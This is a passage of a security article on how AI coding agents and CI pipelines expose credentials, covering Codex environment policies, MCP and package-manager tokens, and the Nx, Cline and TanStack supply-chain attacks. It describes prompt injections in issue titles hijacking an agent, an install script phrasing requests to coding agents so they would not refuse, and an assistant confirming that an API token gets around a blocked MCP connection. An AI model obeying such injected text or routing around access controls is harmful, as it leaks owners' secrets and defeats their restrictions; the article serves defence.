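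It therefore makes sense to limit the damage a leaked API key can do. Microsoft advises using a separate key for each workflow and environment, which also lets the owner revoke one key without stopping every other workflow. It also advises watching for use from new addresses, sudden increases in traffic or calls to services the workflow has never used. Microsoft suggests telling the agent in its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, to treat text in issues and files as data and not instructions. It considers this an extra layer that stops simple attacks, which seems right because its own test got past the model's refusals.

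### Choosing which variables a command receives

Scrubbing removes the variables that a program recognises as credentials. An environment allowlist passes a command only the variables that somebody has listed, so it keeps out credentials that nobody thought of.

Codex supports both methods. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a policy that controls which variables Codex passes to the processes it starts. The user chooses to start with the full environment, a small core set or nothing. Codex can then remove variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, and the user can add further exclusions and an allowlist. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) says that Codex applies these steps in that order and finally adds any values the user has set explicitly. A credential set this way reaches every command, even if its name is not on the allowlist.

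The example below starts with the full environment of a job that runs a shop's tests against a local database, then compares the name filter with an allowlist of `PATH` and `TEST_DATABASE_URL`.

| Variable with dummy value | Contains a credential? | Passed on by the name filter? | Passed on by the allowlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH=/usr/bin` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `TEST_DATABASE_URL=postgres://localhost/test` | No | Yes | Yes |
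| `GITHUB_TOKEN=DUMMY_TOKEN` | Yes | No | No |
| `DATABASE_URL=postgres://app:DUMMY@db.example.com/shop` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM=false` | No | No | No |

The name filter misses the production database password because nothing in the name `DATABASE_URL` suggests a secret. It also removes a harmless setting for a text-processing library because the setting's name contains TOKEN. The allowlist withholds the database password, but the user has to know which variables the tests need. If the tests needed the library's setting, the user would have to add it to the list.

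Users who want the name filter should check that the confusingly named setting `ignore_default_excludes` is false, which turns the filter on.

A shell can also restore a variable that Codex has removed. A login shell, the kind that sets up a user's session, reads startup files before it runs a command. If one of those files sets `DATABASE_URL`, the command can receive the password again. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* shows that Codex allows login shells by default, and OpenAI lists turning them off as an optional hardening step. Anyone who relies on an allowlist and keeps credentials in shell startup files should probably turn login shells off. Moving the credentials out of those files would be better, since every program the developer starts from a terminal receives them.

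These settings limit the commands that an agent runs, but the agent's own process may still hold the credentials, as Claude Code's did in Microsoft's test. Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates other coding agents, avoids this by filtering the environment variables before an agent starts. Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation* warns that without the filter, every agent would inherit the operator's database addresses, CI tokens and API keys, any of which could end up in a prompt or a commit message. With the filter on, an agent receives only the variables it needs, so none of its tools can find the others in its environment, including a file-reading tool that runs inside the agent's process.

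Developers can do the same without special software by starting the agent from a terminal that does not contain their credentials, though the agent still needs a way to log in to its model provider. Before the agent starts work, Codex's cloud service likewise removes the secrets that users configured. None of these filters affects a `.env` file in the project folder, so that file has to stay out of the workspace or contain only test values.

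### Credentials written into tool-server configuration

Many agents also use tool servers, programs that let them search a company's documents, query a database or use other services. Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A configuration file lists the servers the agent should start and the environment to give them. Astrix Security's *Astrix researchers uncover credential risk in the majority of MCP servers*, based on more than 5,200 public repositories, found that 88% of the servers required credentials and that environment variables carried 79% of the API keys.

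A user can put a credential directly in the configuration file or give only the name of the environment variable that holds it. Codex, for example, lets users name the variable that holds a server's bearer token. Teams often commit these files so that everyone gets the same tools, and committing a file that contains only the variable's name doesn't reveal the credential. The server still receives the credential when it runs, and other programs under the same account may still be able to read it.

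In September 2026, the security company Hush Security published a count of how often people write the credential into the file. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports that Hush analysed around 82,000 configuration files from public GitHub repositories and found an actual credential in 12% of the places where one could go. The other places contained things like variable references or placeholders, or were empty. A file can have several such places, so the share of files or projects that leaked a secret may differ from 12%.

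Hush found the files by searching GitHub for the filenames that major coding agents use. GitHub's search covers only each repository's default branch, leaves out forks and limits the number of results per query, so Hush treats its figures as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the total number of exposed credentials, but the 12% could be too high or too low for public files in general, depending on which ones the search returned. The count also doesn't directly measure exposure in private repositories, where people may be less careful.

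Hush did not try to log in with any of the values, so nobody knows how many still worked. Of the values, 55% had no format that identified the service they belonged to. The researchers used the name, length and randomness of each of these to judge whether it was likely to be a credential. Some of those judgements may be wrong, although Hush says very few of the values were harmless identifiers. A secret scanner that looks only for the formats of well-known services would miss this group, which includes many tokens for companies' internal MCP servers.

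In an older count, cited by NHI Management Group, *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* found 24,008 unique secrets exposed in MCP configuration files during 2025. Both this figure and Hush's 12% indicate that the problem is common, but they cannot show whether it is growing, because the first is a number of secrets and the second is a share of the places where one could be.

Many of the credentials Hush found would also give a thief broad or long-lasting access. Among those whose scope the researchers could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Among those with a known expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default. Of all the hardcoded credentials, 24% were of a type that has this broad scope and does not expire by default.

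An MCP server's limits cannot restrict an agent that has another credential for the same service. In a second incident NordLayer observed, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from the company's Confluence documentation, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether an API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. To keep those pages from the assistant, the company needed to restrict such a token's permissions in Confluence itself.

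Removing a credential from a configuration file does not remove it from the repository's history. Hush checked up to seven earlier versions of 7,681 files that had contained credentials. In 243 of those files, somebody had deleted a secret that was still in an earlier commit. The owner has to revoke the credential at the service that issued it.

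## Package-manager configuration: registry tokens in Codex cloud

Package managers, like tool servers, often read their credentials from configuration files. A package manager downloads the libraries a project depends on from a registry, a server that stores packages. Anyone can install public packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, without logging in. But many companies also have private packages, such as a payment library that several of their projects share, which require a credential to download. A coding agent usually can't run a project's tests until its packages are installed, so a task on company code often starts with a registry login.

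### Where package managers keep a login

| Tool | Usual place | Example with dummy values |
|---|---|---|
| npm and pnpm (JavaScript) | `.npmrc` in the project folder or home directory | `//registry.example.com/:_authToken=DUMMY_TOKEN` |
| pip (Python) | Index URL in `pip.conf` or a requirements file | `https://user:DUMMY_TOKEN@pypi.example.com/simple` |
| pip, git, curl and others | `.netrc` in the home directory | `machine pypi.example.com login user password DUMMY` |
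| Maven (Java) | `settings.xml` in the `.m2` folder | `<password>DUMMY</password>` |
| Docker (container images) | `config.json` in the `.docker` folder | `"auth": "dXNlcjpEVU1NWQ=="` |

A program that opens one of these files can usually read the credential. Docker stores its credential in base64, which is as easy to decode as git's authorization header. Docker can use a credential helper instead, with the same limits as git's helpers. Maven can encrypt passwords, but it normally keeps the master password in a second file in the same folder, so a program that can read both files can decrypt the passwords. Several tools read `.netrc`, so a login that a developer adds for one of them is available to the others.

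As in tool-server configuration, a committed `.npmrc` file can contain the variable `${NPM_TOKEN}` instead of the token itself. The package manager fills in the value when it runs.

Someone who checks a machine only for `.npmrc` files may miss a token saved by pnpm, an alternative to npm's own program. According to pnpm's *Authentication Settings*, the login command now saves tokens in `auth.ini` in pnpm's configuration directory. Some earlier releases of version 12 saved them in `config.yaml`.

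These files don't show what a token allows, because the same line in `.npmrc` can hold a download-only token or a publishing token. A thief with a download-only token can read a company's private packages, which contain its source code. With a publishing token, the thief can also release a new version of a package, which other people will then install and run. That is how someone made an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline in February 2026. npm and GitHub's package registry both let owners create download-only tokens, and an agent needs at most one of these to install packages and run tests. But if a developer publishes packages from a laptop, an agent on that laptop can probably read a publishing token.

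### How a Codex cloud task runs

Codex cloud is the version of OpenAI's coding agent that runs in containers on OpenAI's infrastructure. It gives the registry token to the installation step but not to the agent. OpenAI calls this a "two-phase runtime model".

Suppose a shop's website needs a private npm package, and its owner enters the npm token as a secret in the Codex environment's settings. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex creates a container, checks out the repository, and then runs the owner's setup script. The script has internet access and can read the token, so it can download the private package. For projects that use a common package manager, Codex can also install the dependencies without a custom script.

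After setup, Codex removes the secrets and applies the owner's internet setting, which is off by default, before the agent starts. The agent edits code and runs the tests with the packages already installed, then shows the owner its changes, which the owner can turn into a pull request.

The settings page also has a list called "environment variables". The setup script can read values from both lists, but environment variables stay available to the agent for the whole task. An owner who enters the npm token there by mistake exposes it to the agent.

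Other products may order these steps differently. In *Support Secrets in Cloud Agent Environment Setup Script*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user reports that the npm token was missing during setup but that the agent later installed private packages without trouble. This is one user's experience, but an agent that installs private packages has to be able to use the token.

### What a setup script can leave behind

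Codex passes secrets to the setup script through a short-lived file and deletes the file right after setup, according to a member of OpenAI's user operations team in the OpenAI forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*. An older design kept the secrets in an environment variable for the whole task. If the script has saved a copy of a secret somewhere else, deleting the file or the variable does not delete that copy.

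| What the setup script does with the token | What is left when the agent starts |
|---|---|
| Gives it to a single install command as a variable | Normally nothing |
| Puts it in an index URL on pip's command line | Normally nothing in pip's configuration |
| Writes `${NPM_TOKEN}` to `.npmrc` without filling in the value | Only the variable's name |
| Saves the value with npm's configuration command | The token, in `.npmrc` in the home directory |
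| Adds a git rewriting rule that contains it | The token, in `.gitconfig` in the home directory |
| Adds it to the shell startup file `.bashrc` | The token, in the file and in new shells that read it |

The forum thread shows that people write scripts that save tokens. One user's Go project depended on code in other private repositories. The setup script put a GitHub token into a git rewriting rule and then downloaded the dependencies, but at the time a bug kept the token from reaching the script. The OpenAI employee replied that Codex now supplied the token and told the user to run all the git configuration inside the setup script. The reply did not mention removing the rule afterwards.

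This user had refused to write the token directly into the setup script because it would then appear in the task's logs. But a rewriting rule saved for the whole account is easy to overlook, since the script never mentions a file.

A sample script in *Codex Cloud Environments* (2026), a guide by the independent writer Daniel Vaughan, handles a Python token more safely than an npm token. It gives the Python token to pip in an index URL for a single installation, and pip does not normally save that URL. It saves the npm token with npm's configuration command, and because the shell fills in the value before npm receives it, npm writes the token itself to its configuration file.

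As of June 2026, OpenAI's documentation did not mention credentials in files that a setup script saves. The evidence that the agent can read them is therefore indirect, but it is strong. The packages that the script installs are also files, and they must still be there when the agent starts. OpenAI also tells users to add variables to `.bashrc` if they want them to last into the agent phase, which works only if Codex keeps that file. A team can test this with a harmless file before assuming that the agent can or can't read saved credentials.

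Some users want the agent to have their keys. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, another forum thread, a developer whose program calls several AI models asks whether the setup script should copy the API keys into the environment. Another user advises against this because the agent can read everything there. That user has Codex run only the tests that need no keys, then runs the rest locally after Codex proposes its changes. This seems a good approach for most projects, though the agent gets less feedback on code that calls outside services.

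With internet access off, an agent that finds a leftover token can't use it to log in to the registry or GitHub. The token can still enter the context window, and the agent could copy it into a file that later becomes part of a pull request. If the owner turns internet access on, the agent may also be able to use the token or send it to an outside server. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an example in which Codex follows instructions in a GitHub issue and runs a script that sends the last commit message to an attacker's server.

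Owners can limit an agent's web access to certain domains and types of request. Blocking upload requests would stop the agent from publishing to npm, but a download request can still carry a secret in its URL. The security company PromptArmor warns that OpenAI's preset list of domains for common dependencies leaves several ways for data to leak.

### Containers that last up to 12 hours

Codex saves the container after setup and reuses it for up to 12 hours so that new tasks start faster. If the setup script writes a token to `.npmrc`, the saved container presumably includes that file. The agent may then have access to the token in every task that starts from that container, even tasks that don't involve private packages.

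On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the saved container. If an employee leaves a personal GitHub token in a rewriting rule, the token could end up in a colleague's task. The colleague's agent could then read it and, with internet access on, use it to open repositories the colleague has no right to see.

Codex discards the saved container when somebody changes the setup script, the environment variables or the secrets. An owner who replaces a leaked token in the settings therefore gets a new container, but still has to revoke the old token. If the setup script saves the token to disk, the next setup will save the new one there too.

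Leftover files may matter more in future. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Ona, a company whose persistent environments let agents work for longer. A forgotten token in such an environment could remain available for much more than 12 hours, unless somebody deletes it or it expires.

### Keeping the token out of the agent phase

A setup script that passes the token only to the install command leaves nothing to clean up. pnpm, for example, can read a registry token from an environment variable instead of a file. Git can also read a URL rewriting rule from environment variables, which would have worked for the Go project.

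If a tool requires a file, the script can create a temporary one outside the project folder, but it must delete that file before setup ends, even if the installation fails. Codex also has an optional maintenance script, which updates dependencies when a task reuses a saved container. If that script logs in again, it needs its own cleanup. During a trial run, the team can search the container for the token after cleanup and print only the names of files that contain it.

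A download-only token is also worth using, because someone will eventually change the script and forget the cleanup. For a git rewriting rule, this means a token with read-only access to just the repositories the project depends on. The agent could still read private code with it, but could not push changes or publish a package.

A registry mirror is a server that fetches packages from other registries and passes them on. It stores the credentials for those registries, so the workspace doesn't need them. A mirror used by a company's own CI runners can accept requests only from the internal network and may not require a credential from them. Codex cloud runs outside that network, so a mirror it reaches over the internet should require a credential, preferably one that can download only the packages the project uses.

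A team can also copy its dependencies into the repository (vendoring), a workaround the user with the Go project mentions. The setup script then needs no token to fetch them, but the repository grows and somebody has to update the copies.

### pnpm's rules for a project's own .npmrc

These measures keep the token from the agent, but the setup script still has the token and internet access while it installs packages. In June 2026, pnpm's maintainers fixed a vulnerability that let a malicious repository steal a token during installation.

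Until then, pnpm replaced the names of environment variables with their values wherever it found them, even in an `.npmrc` file that came with the repository. *Why pnpm no longer expands environment variables in a repository's .npmrc* (Kochan, 2026) describes how an attacker could use this to steal tokens. The attacker could publish a repository whose `.npmrc` set their own server as the registry and included the name of a common variable, such as one holding a CI token. When somebody installed the project's packages, pnpm replaced the name with the real token and sent it to that server. pnpm did this while working out which packages to download, so blocking install scripts didn't prevent the leak. A coding agent could easily have caused such a leak, because installing dependencies is often the first thing it does in an unfamiliar repository.

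Since versions 10.34.2 and 11.5.3, pnpm no longer fills in variables in registry addresses, proxy addresses or credentials set in a project's `.npmrc`. It ignores most settings that contain such variables and prints a warning. If the variable is in a registry address, current versions stop with an error, because otherwise pnpm might download a package of the same name from a different registry.

pnpm still fills in variables in the user's own configuration, which a repository cannot change. Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, writes that a token belongs in "a location you control", not in one that comes with the code. pnpm applies the same reasoning to token helpers, which are programs that fetch a fresh token when needed. Only the user's configuration can name one, since a repository could otherwise make pnpm run any program.

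The change broke builds for some teams that had followed the common advice to commit `.npmrc` files with variable names instead of the token itself. One of the replacements in pnpm's manual is to save the token in the user's configuration during a CI job. This works well on a runner that exists for only one job, but in Codex cloud it would leave a copy that the agent could read. Supplying the token in an environment variable is better there.

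Teams that can't change all their builds can set a variable that makes pnpm trust the project's `.npmrc` again. pnpm warns that this turns off the protection for the whole checkout, so it is suitable only where every repository is trustworthy, which rules out agents that work on strangers' code.

The new rules did not cover every setting. According to the software company Inedo, pnpm still filled in variables in the proxy settings of `pnpm-workspace.yaml`, another file that comes with the repository, so an attacker could use those settings to steal a token. CraftedSignal's *Environment Secret Exfiltration via pnpm-workspace.yaml Proxy Settings* (2026), a September advisory, lists versions up to 10.34.4 and 11.10.9 as affected. Both ranges include the releases with the June fix. Updating pnpm helps, and so does an environment allowlist that gives the install command only the token it needs.

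### Install scripts and the Nx compromise

A package can also contain an install script, code that the package manager runs during installation, for instance to compile part of the package. In Codex cloud, this script runs during setup, when both the secrets and internet access are available. Removing the secrets afterwards does not help if the script has already sent them elsewhere.

The August 2025 attack on Nx used an install script and could reach many machines because Nx had about 6 million installs a week. The attacker first stole the project's npm publishing token, according to the Nx team's account in *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025).

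The theft began in a workflow that checked pull request titles and had no access to the npm token. A mistake in the workflow allowed a specially written title to run as code. The team added the workflow on 21 August, and somebody publicly pointed out the flaw that evening. The team removed the workflow from the main branch the next day, but an old branch still contained it. On 24 August, the attacker used that branch to run code and obtained a GitHub token with write access, then used this token to start the separate publishing workflow with an altered script that sent out the npm token. The team had assumed that the title check could not expose secrets because it had none of its own.

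The first malicious versions appeared on 26 August at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time. Nx's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), lists eight malicious versions of the main package. npm removed them at 10:44 p.m., so Strumpflohner says the attack lasted four hours. But according to the advisory, npm did not remove two smaller packages, `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`, until 6:20 the next morning, almost 12 hours after their release.

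The install script tried to use the coding agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q for its search, according to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*. It told the agent to list configuration and environment files without their contents, which may have made the request look harmless to a model that would have refused to collect passwords. The script then used GitHub's command-line tool to put the stolen data in a public repository under the victim's account. A network rule that allowed GitHub would not have stopped this. CNCF TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 such repositories.

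Some victims had no Nx projects. They had an Nx extension in VS Code, and when they opened the editor, the extension installed the latest version of Nx to check its version number. The advisory lists AI agents among the other programs that might install a package without the user intending it.

Stolen credentials could still be used after the packages were removed from npm. On 28 August, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, according to *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, a timeline from the security company Safety. The advisory tells victims to revoke their GitHub tokens and replace their other credentials. It also tells companies to delete the malicious versions from their registry mirrors, which could otherwise keep supplying them. Nx no longer uses npm tokens for publishing, and npm now accepts Nx releases only from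 an approved CI job.

A lockfile, which records the exact version of each package, would have kept many projects on a safe version of Nx during those hours, as long as nobody updated the lockfile. It would not have helped with the editor extension, which always installed the latest version. Some package managers can also block versions published less than a day or so ago. A one-day wait would have been enough here, but waiting delays urgent security fixes too.

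Blocking install scripts would have stopped this attack, and pnpm has blocked them by default since version 10. Some packages need their install scripts, so a setup script can install them in two steps. It first uses the token to download the packages with install scripts turned off. It then deletes the token and any file that contains it, and runs only the install scripts that the team has approved. The approved scripts still have internet access, but they can't read the deleted token.

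Malicious code can also be in the library itself and run when the agent starts the tests. By then, Codex has turned off internet access by default. It has also removed its secrets, so the code will not find the registry token unless the setup script left a copy behind.

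## A stolen publishing token: the Cline release of February 2026

Codex cloud removes a registry token before the agent starts. On CI runners, teams often protect a token by giving it only to the job that needs it. Cline's project, which makes an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installs, did this. An AI agent read strangers' bug reports in a job that had no publishing token, but in February 2026 someone still used Cline's npm token to publish a version its developers had not made.

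### From the triage workflow to the release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow to sort and answer new issues on GitHub. It ran Claude through Anthropic's GitHub Action, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. Claude could run shell commands, but the job's GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues. The only other secret in the job was an Anthropic API key.

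The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered in late December that a prompt injection in an issue's title could take over this job. As he recounts in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he reported it privately on 1 January and tried three more times to reach Cline. He got no real answer and published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the workflow and started to rotate its credentials, which means issuing new ones and revoking the old.

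The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, a registry for editor extensions. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens. But one npm token still worked, and at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), this version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added install script. The script installed OpenClaw, the agent from Huang's test on the Raspberry Pi. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later, and revoked the token. The security company StepSecurity put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Some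 downloads may have been automated, so fewer people could have been affected.

The attack did not affect Cline's editor extensions, because the team had correctly replaced the extensions' publishing tokens on 9 February. Rizwan describes the harm as low, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But the attacker could have used an install script like the one in the Nx attack instead.

### What Khan demonstrated and what Cline confirmed

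Khan tested the first part of the attack in his own copy of the repository, using his own API key, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. He worked out the rest, from the triage job to the publishing tokens, by reading Cline's workflow files.

Khan also found signs that somebody had attacked the real project. Several of Cline's nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed in an unusual way that matched a tool he had published. He considered the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker had used it.

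Cline confirms that the workflow was vulnerable, that an exposed npm token remained active, and that somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have got from an issue title to the token, but gives no evidence that one did. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw. AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* says only that the actor "reportedly" did so, which fits the evidence better. The failed runs and the anonymous message make Khan's route likely but don't prove it.

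### How a shared cache connected the two jobs

A build cache stores files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. On GitHub, workflows that run on a repository's default branch share one cache. A job can read and write this cache even if caching appears nowhere in its workflow file.

Cline's triage workflow and the nightly workflow that published test versions of Cline both ran on the default branch. The nightly workflow loaded its packages from the cache and had access to the publishing tokens. Code running in the triage job could therefore leave altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would later run them with access to those tokens. Reviewing the project's commits would not have revealed the tampering, because the repository did not change.

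GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, but this protection is weak because a job can create a new entry once the old one is deleted. In November 2025, GitHub started deleting old entries sooner when a cache grows too large, which according to Khan made this kind of attack much easier.

Cline's production release workflow did not use the cache, but its nightly tokens were just as powerful as its production tokens. An npm token can be limited to one package, and Cline published nightly and production versions of its command-line program under the same package name. Cline told Khan that its production releases also required a maintainer's approval, but the workflow enforced that approval, and someone with the token could publish from any computer without running the workflow.

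To decide whether two jobs are really separate, a team therefore has to check which files the less trusted job can write and the more trusted job later reads. These files could be in caches, artifacts, branches or container images. The npm token was never in the triage job's environment, so scrubbing that environment would not have protected it.

Cline has since removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. This makes releases a few minutes slower, which Khan considers worthwhile. He also recommends limiting a triage agent to reading files and running the few GitHub commands it needs. His advice to publish nightly versions under a separate package name, with a separate token, seems especially useful. Even if the team overlooked some other connection between the jobs, a stolen nightly token could then affect only people who had chosen to install nightly versions.

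### Why the token still worked eight days later

When Cline rotated its credentials on 9 February, somebody deleted the wrong npm token. The team then checked the organisation's token page on npm, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed token was still active.

The anonymous message was a good reason to check again, but Cline answered that its rotation was complete. It later admitted to Khan that it should have investigated more carefully. Cline had also compared its source code with all 41 npm versions from the weeks when the flaw existed and found no unauthorised release. That was evidence that nobody had misused the token so far, but the token could still be active.

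A more reliable check is to make a harmless request to npm with the old token after revoking it and see whether npm rejects the request. Rizwan writes that Cline now tests revocation or matches the token's fingerprint instead of relying on a dashboard. GitHub does not show a secret's value after it is stored, so a team with no other copy should run this test in a job before overwriting the old value.

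Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, also failed to rotate a leaked credential in May 2026. A malicious package had run on its CI runners and leaked several credentials. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company believed it had rotated them all. Three days after the leak, somebody used the one it had missed to start copying the company's repositories, and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

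After confirming the intrusion, Grafana Labs suspended all its GitHub applications within about three and a half hours, including those it had no reason to suspect. This disrupts more work than revoking selected credentials, but it is safer when nobody knows which ones have leaked.

Both companies tried to rotate their credentials quickly and thought they had finished. Manual rotation works only if somebody has a complete list of the credentials and revokes the right ones. An expiry date disables even a credential that everybody has forgotten.

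### npm's current token rules

GitHub, which owns npm, has limited the lifetimes of tokens with write access since late 2025 (*Strengthening npm security*, 2025). It also announced the end of an older type of token (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). Two-factor authentication, which appears in the table below, requires a person to prove their identity a second time, for example with a security key.

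| Credential | Lifetime | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Classic token | npm revoked all of them on 9 December 2025 | Nothing |
| Session from `npm login` | Two hours | Work on a developer's own machine |
| Granular token with write access | 7 days by default, 90 days at most | Publishing, with two-factor authentication by default |
| The same token, set to skip two-factor authentication | 7 days by default, 90 days at most | Publishing without a person, until about January 2027 |

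When GitHub introduced the 90-day limit, it also set existing tokens with write access to expire by 3 February 2026, according to its *npm security update* (2025). If npm applied these rules to Cline's token, the token was at most 90 days old on 17 February, and the limit was too long to prevent that day's unauthorised release. With the default lifetime of seven days, a token that existed at the time of the failed rotation would have expired by 16 February, one day before the release. But Cline would have needed a new token every week for its nightly releases, and a thief could have published sooner.

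In July 2026, GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced that tokens that skip two-factor authentication can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change who may publish a package. Rotation is also more reliable because a thief can no longer use a stolen token of this kind to create another and keep access after the owner revokes the first. From about January 2027, these tokens will only be able to read private packages and submit new versions for a maintainer's approval.

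### Publishing by workload identity

A project can also publish without storing a token. With workload identity, a job obtains a signed statement of its identity and exchanges it for a short-lived credential. Registries call this trusted publishing. PyPI, the main Python registry, began offering it in 2023 (Trail of Bits, *Trusted publishing*, 2023), and npm followed in July 2025.

The package's owner first tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package, and can also name a GitHub environment, a group of settings that can require approval before a job runs. A release then works like this:

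1. The release job asks GitHub for an identity statement, which it can do only if the workflow file gives it permission.
2. GitHub signs a statement that identifies the repository, the workflow and any environment, and that is meant only for npm.
3. npm's command-line program sends the statement to the registry.
4. The registry checks who issued the statement and compares its contents with the owner's settings.
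5. If everything matches, the registry issues a token for that one package, and the job publishes with it.

Optimism's *Stop rotating npm tokens*, written by a team that made this switch, reports that the token lasts minutes. If Cline had published this way and had no old tokens left, someone who broke into its nightly job in early February would have had no usable npm token on 17 February. Cline would also have had no npm token to rotate.

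But setting up trusted publishing does not turn off existing tokens. npm still accepts them unless the owner changes the package's settings to disallow tokens, so a forgotten token like Cline's would still work. Trusted publishing also doesn't cover downloads, so a job that installs private packages still needs a download-only token.

Cline now publishes to npm only through GitHub Actions with workload identity. Its versions carry provenance, a signed record of the workflow run and commit they came from. This would make a release like 2.3.0 easier to spot, because someone publishing from another computer with a stolen token cannot produce a record from Cline's workflow.

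### The TanStack attack: malicious code inside the release job

With workload identity, the registry can verify which job is publishing, but not whether all the code running in that job is trustworthy. In May 2026, an attacker extracted one of the short-lived credentials used for this from a release job at TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript libraries. In its 2025 documentation, npm had written that these credentials "cannot be extracted or reused".

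TanStack's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), states that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes on 11 May. Malicious code ran inside the real release job, took the identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish. The attacker did not steal an npm token or change the publishing workflow. The registry accepted the releases because the identity was genuine. The token's short lifetime did not prevent this because the attacker used it immediately.

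The malicious code reached the job through a shared cache, as Khan had described for Cline. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker had opened a pull request the day before. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from the pull request with access to the main repository's cache, although nobody had approved the change. The release workflow later loaded the altered files, and the malicious code ran during the tests.

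Outside researchers noticed the malicious versions within about 20 minutes. TanStack said detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the tests. By then, other organisations, including Grafana Labs, had installed the packages. The malware stole their credentials and tried to publish infected versions of any packages they maintained.

TanStack has since cleared its caches and removed the workflow patterns that made the attack possible. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that it also switched to a caching step with more cautious defaults.

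A coding agent working in a release job could misuse the job's identity in the same way. If a prompt injection took over an agent fixing a failing test there, the agent could request an identity statement and publish a package, even though the job had no stored token.

### Separating the build from the release

npm's example workflow installs a project's dependencies, builds and tests the package, and publishes it in a single job. The job has permission to request an identity statement the whole time, so any dependency that runs code during the tests could request one too.

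Using two jobs is safer. The first builds and tests the package without permission to request an identity statement, then saves the package file. The second has that permission and runs on a fresh runner, where it only uploads the file. It must not install the project's dependencies, restore a cache or run tests, since each could bring untrusted code into the job.

*The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, a post on the developer blog Arrange Act Assert, recommends granting only the publishing job the identity permission and tying that job to an environment restricted to the main branch. This stops someone from publishing through a workflow on another branch. But the publishing job in the post's example still builds and tests the package, so a malicious dependency could use the job's identity.

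Even with two jobs, malicious code in the first can alter the package before the second uploads it, so somebody needs to check the package before other people can install it. npm added a way to do this in May 2026, eleven days after the TanStack attack. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes the feature, called staged publishing. The workflow uploads a new version to a queue, and a maintainer approves it using two-factor authentication. The owner can also make npm reject any attempt by the workflow to publish directly.

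At TanStack, staged publishing would have left 84 unexpected versions in the queue, and the attacker would have needed a maintainer to approve them. It would have helped Cline only if the stolen token could not publish directly, so an owner who requires approval should also disallow tokens that can publish directly.

Since September 2026, npm has allowed a package to have several trusted publishing configurations, such as one for nightly versions and one for production. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) warns that these configurations do not restrict one another, because npm accepts a request that matches any of them. If the nightly configuration allows direct publishing, an attacker who takes over that workflow can skip the approval that production releases require. GitHub recommends that every configuration allow only staging. npm also scans each staged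 version for malware, and a maintainer cannot approve it until the scan is complete.

A maintainer who checks only the source code before approving a release could miss an attack, because the install script in Cline 2.3.0 was in the published package but not in the repository. The maintainer should compare the staged package with the previous release. Someone who has to do this every night will probably stop looking closely. If nightly versions have their own package name, a team can let its workflow publish them directly and save the careful review for the package that most people install.

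## Cloud metadata services: temporary credentials available on request

A release job that publishes by workload identity gets a credential when it needs one, so it doesn't have to store a token. Programs on cloud machines can also request temporary credentials from a metadata service, which supplies them, along with configuration, at an address reachable from inside the machine. Coding agents often work on such machines, such as CI runners that a company rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud. Unless someone blocks access, an agent's commands can reach the metadata service as easily as the company's own programs can.

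### How a machine gets credentials without a stored key

Suppose a company hosts its CI runners on AWS and saves every finished build in a storage bucket, a container for files in the cloud. The company creates a role, an identity with its own list of permissions, that allows uploads to the bucket, and attaches it to the runners. It could instead create an access key and copy it to each runner, but the key would work until somebody revoked it.

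When a build is ready, the upload works like this:

1. The upload program sends a web request to `169.254.169.254`, the local address of the metadata service.
2. The service returns temporary credentials for the role.
3. The program signs its upload request with these credentials and sends it to AWS.
4. AWS checks the signature and the expiry time, and accepts the upload if the role's permissions allow it.

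The program requests new credentials when its current ones are about to expire. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, new credentials are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so even a program that runs for days always has valid credentials.

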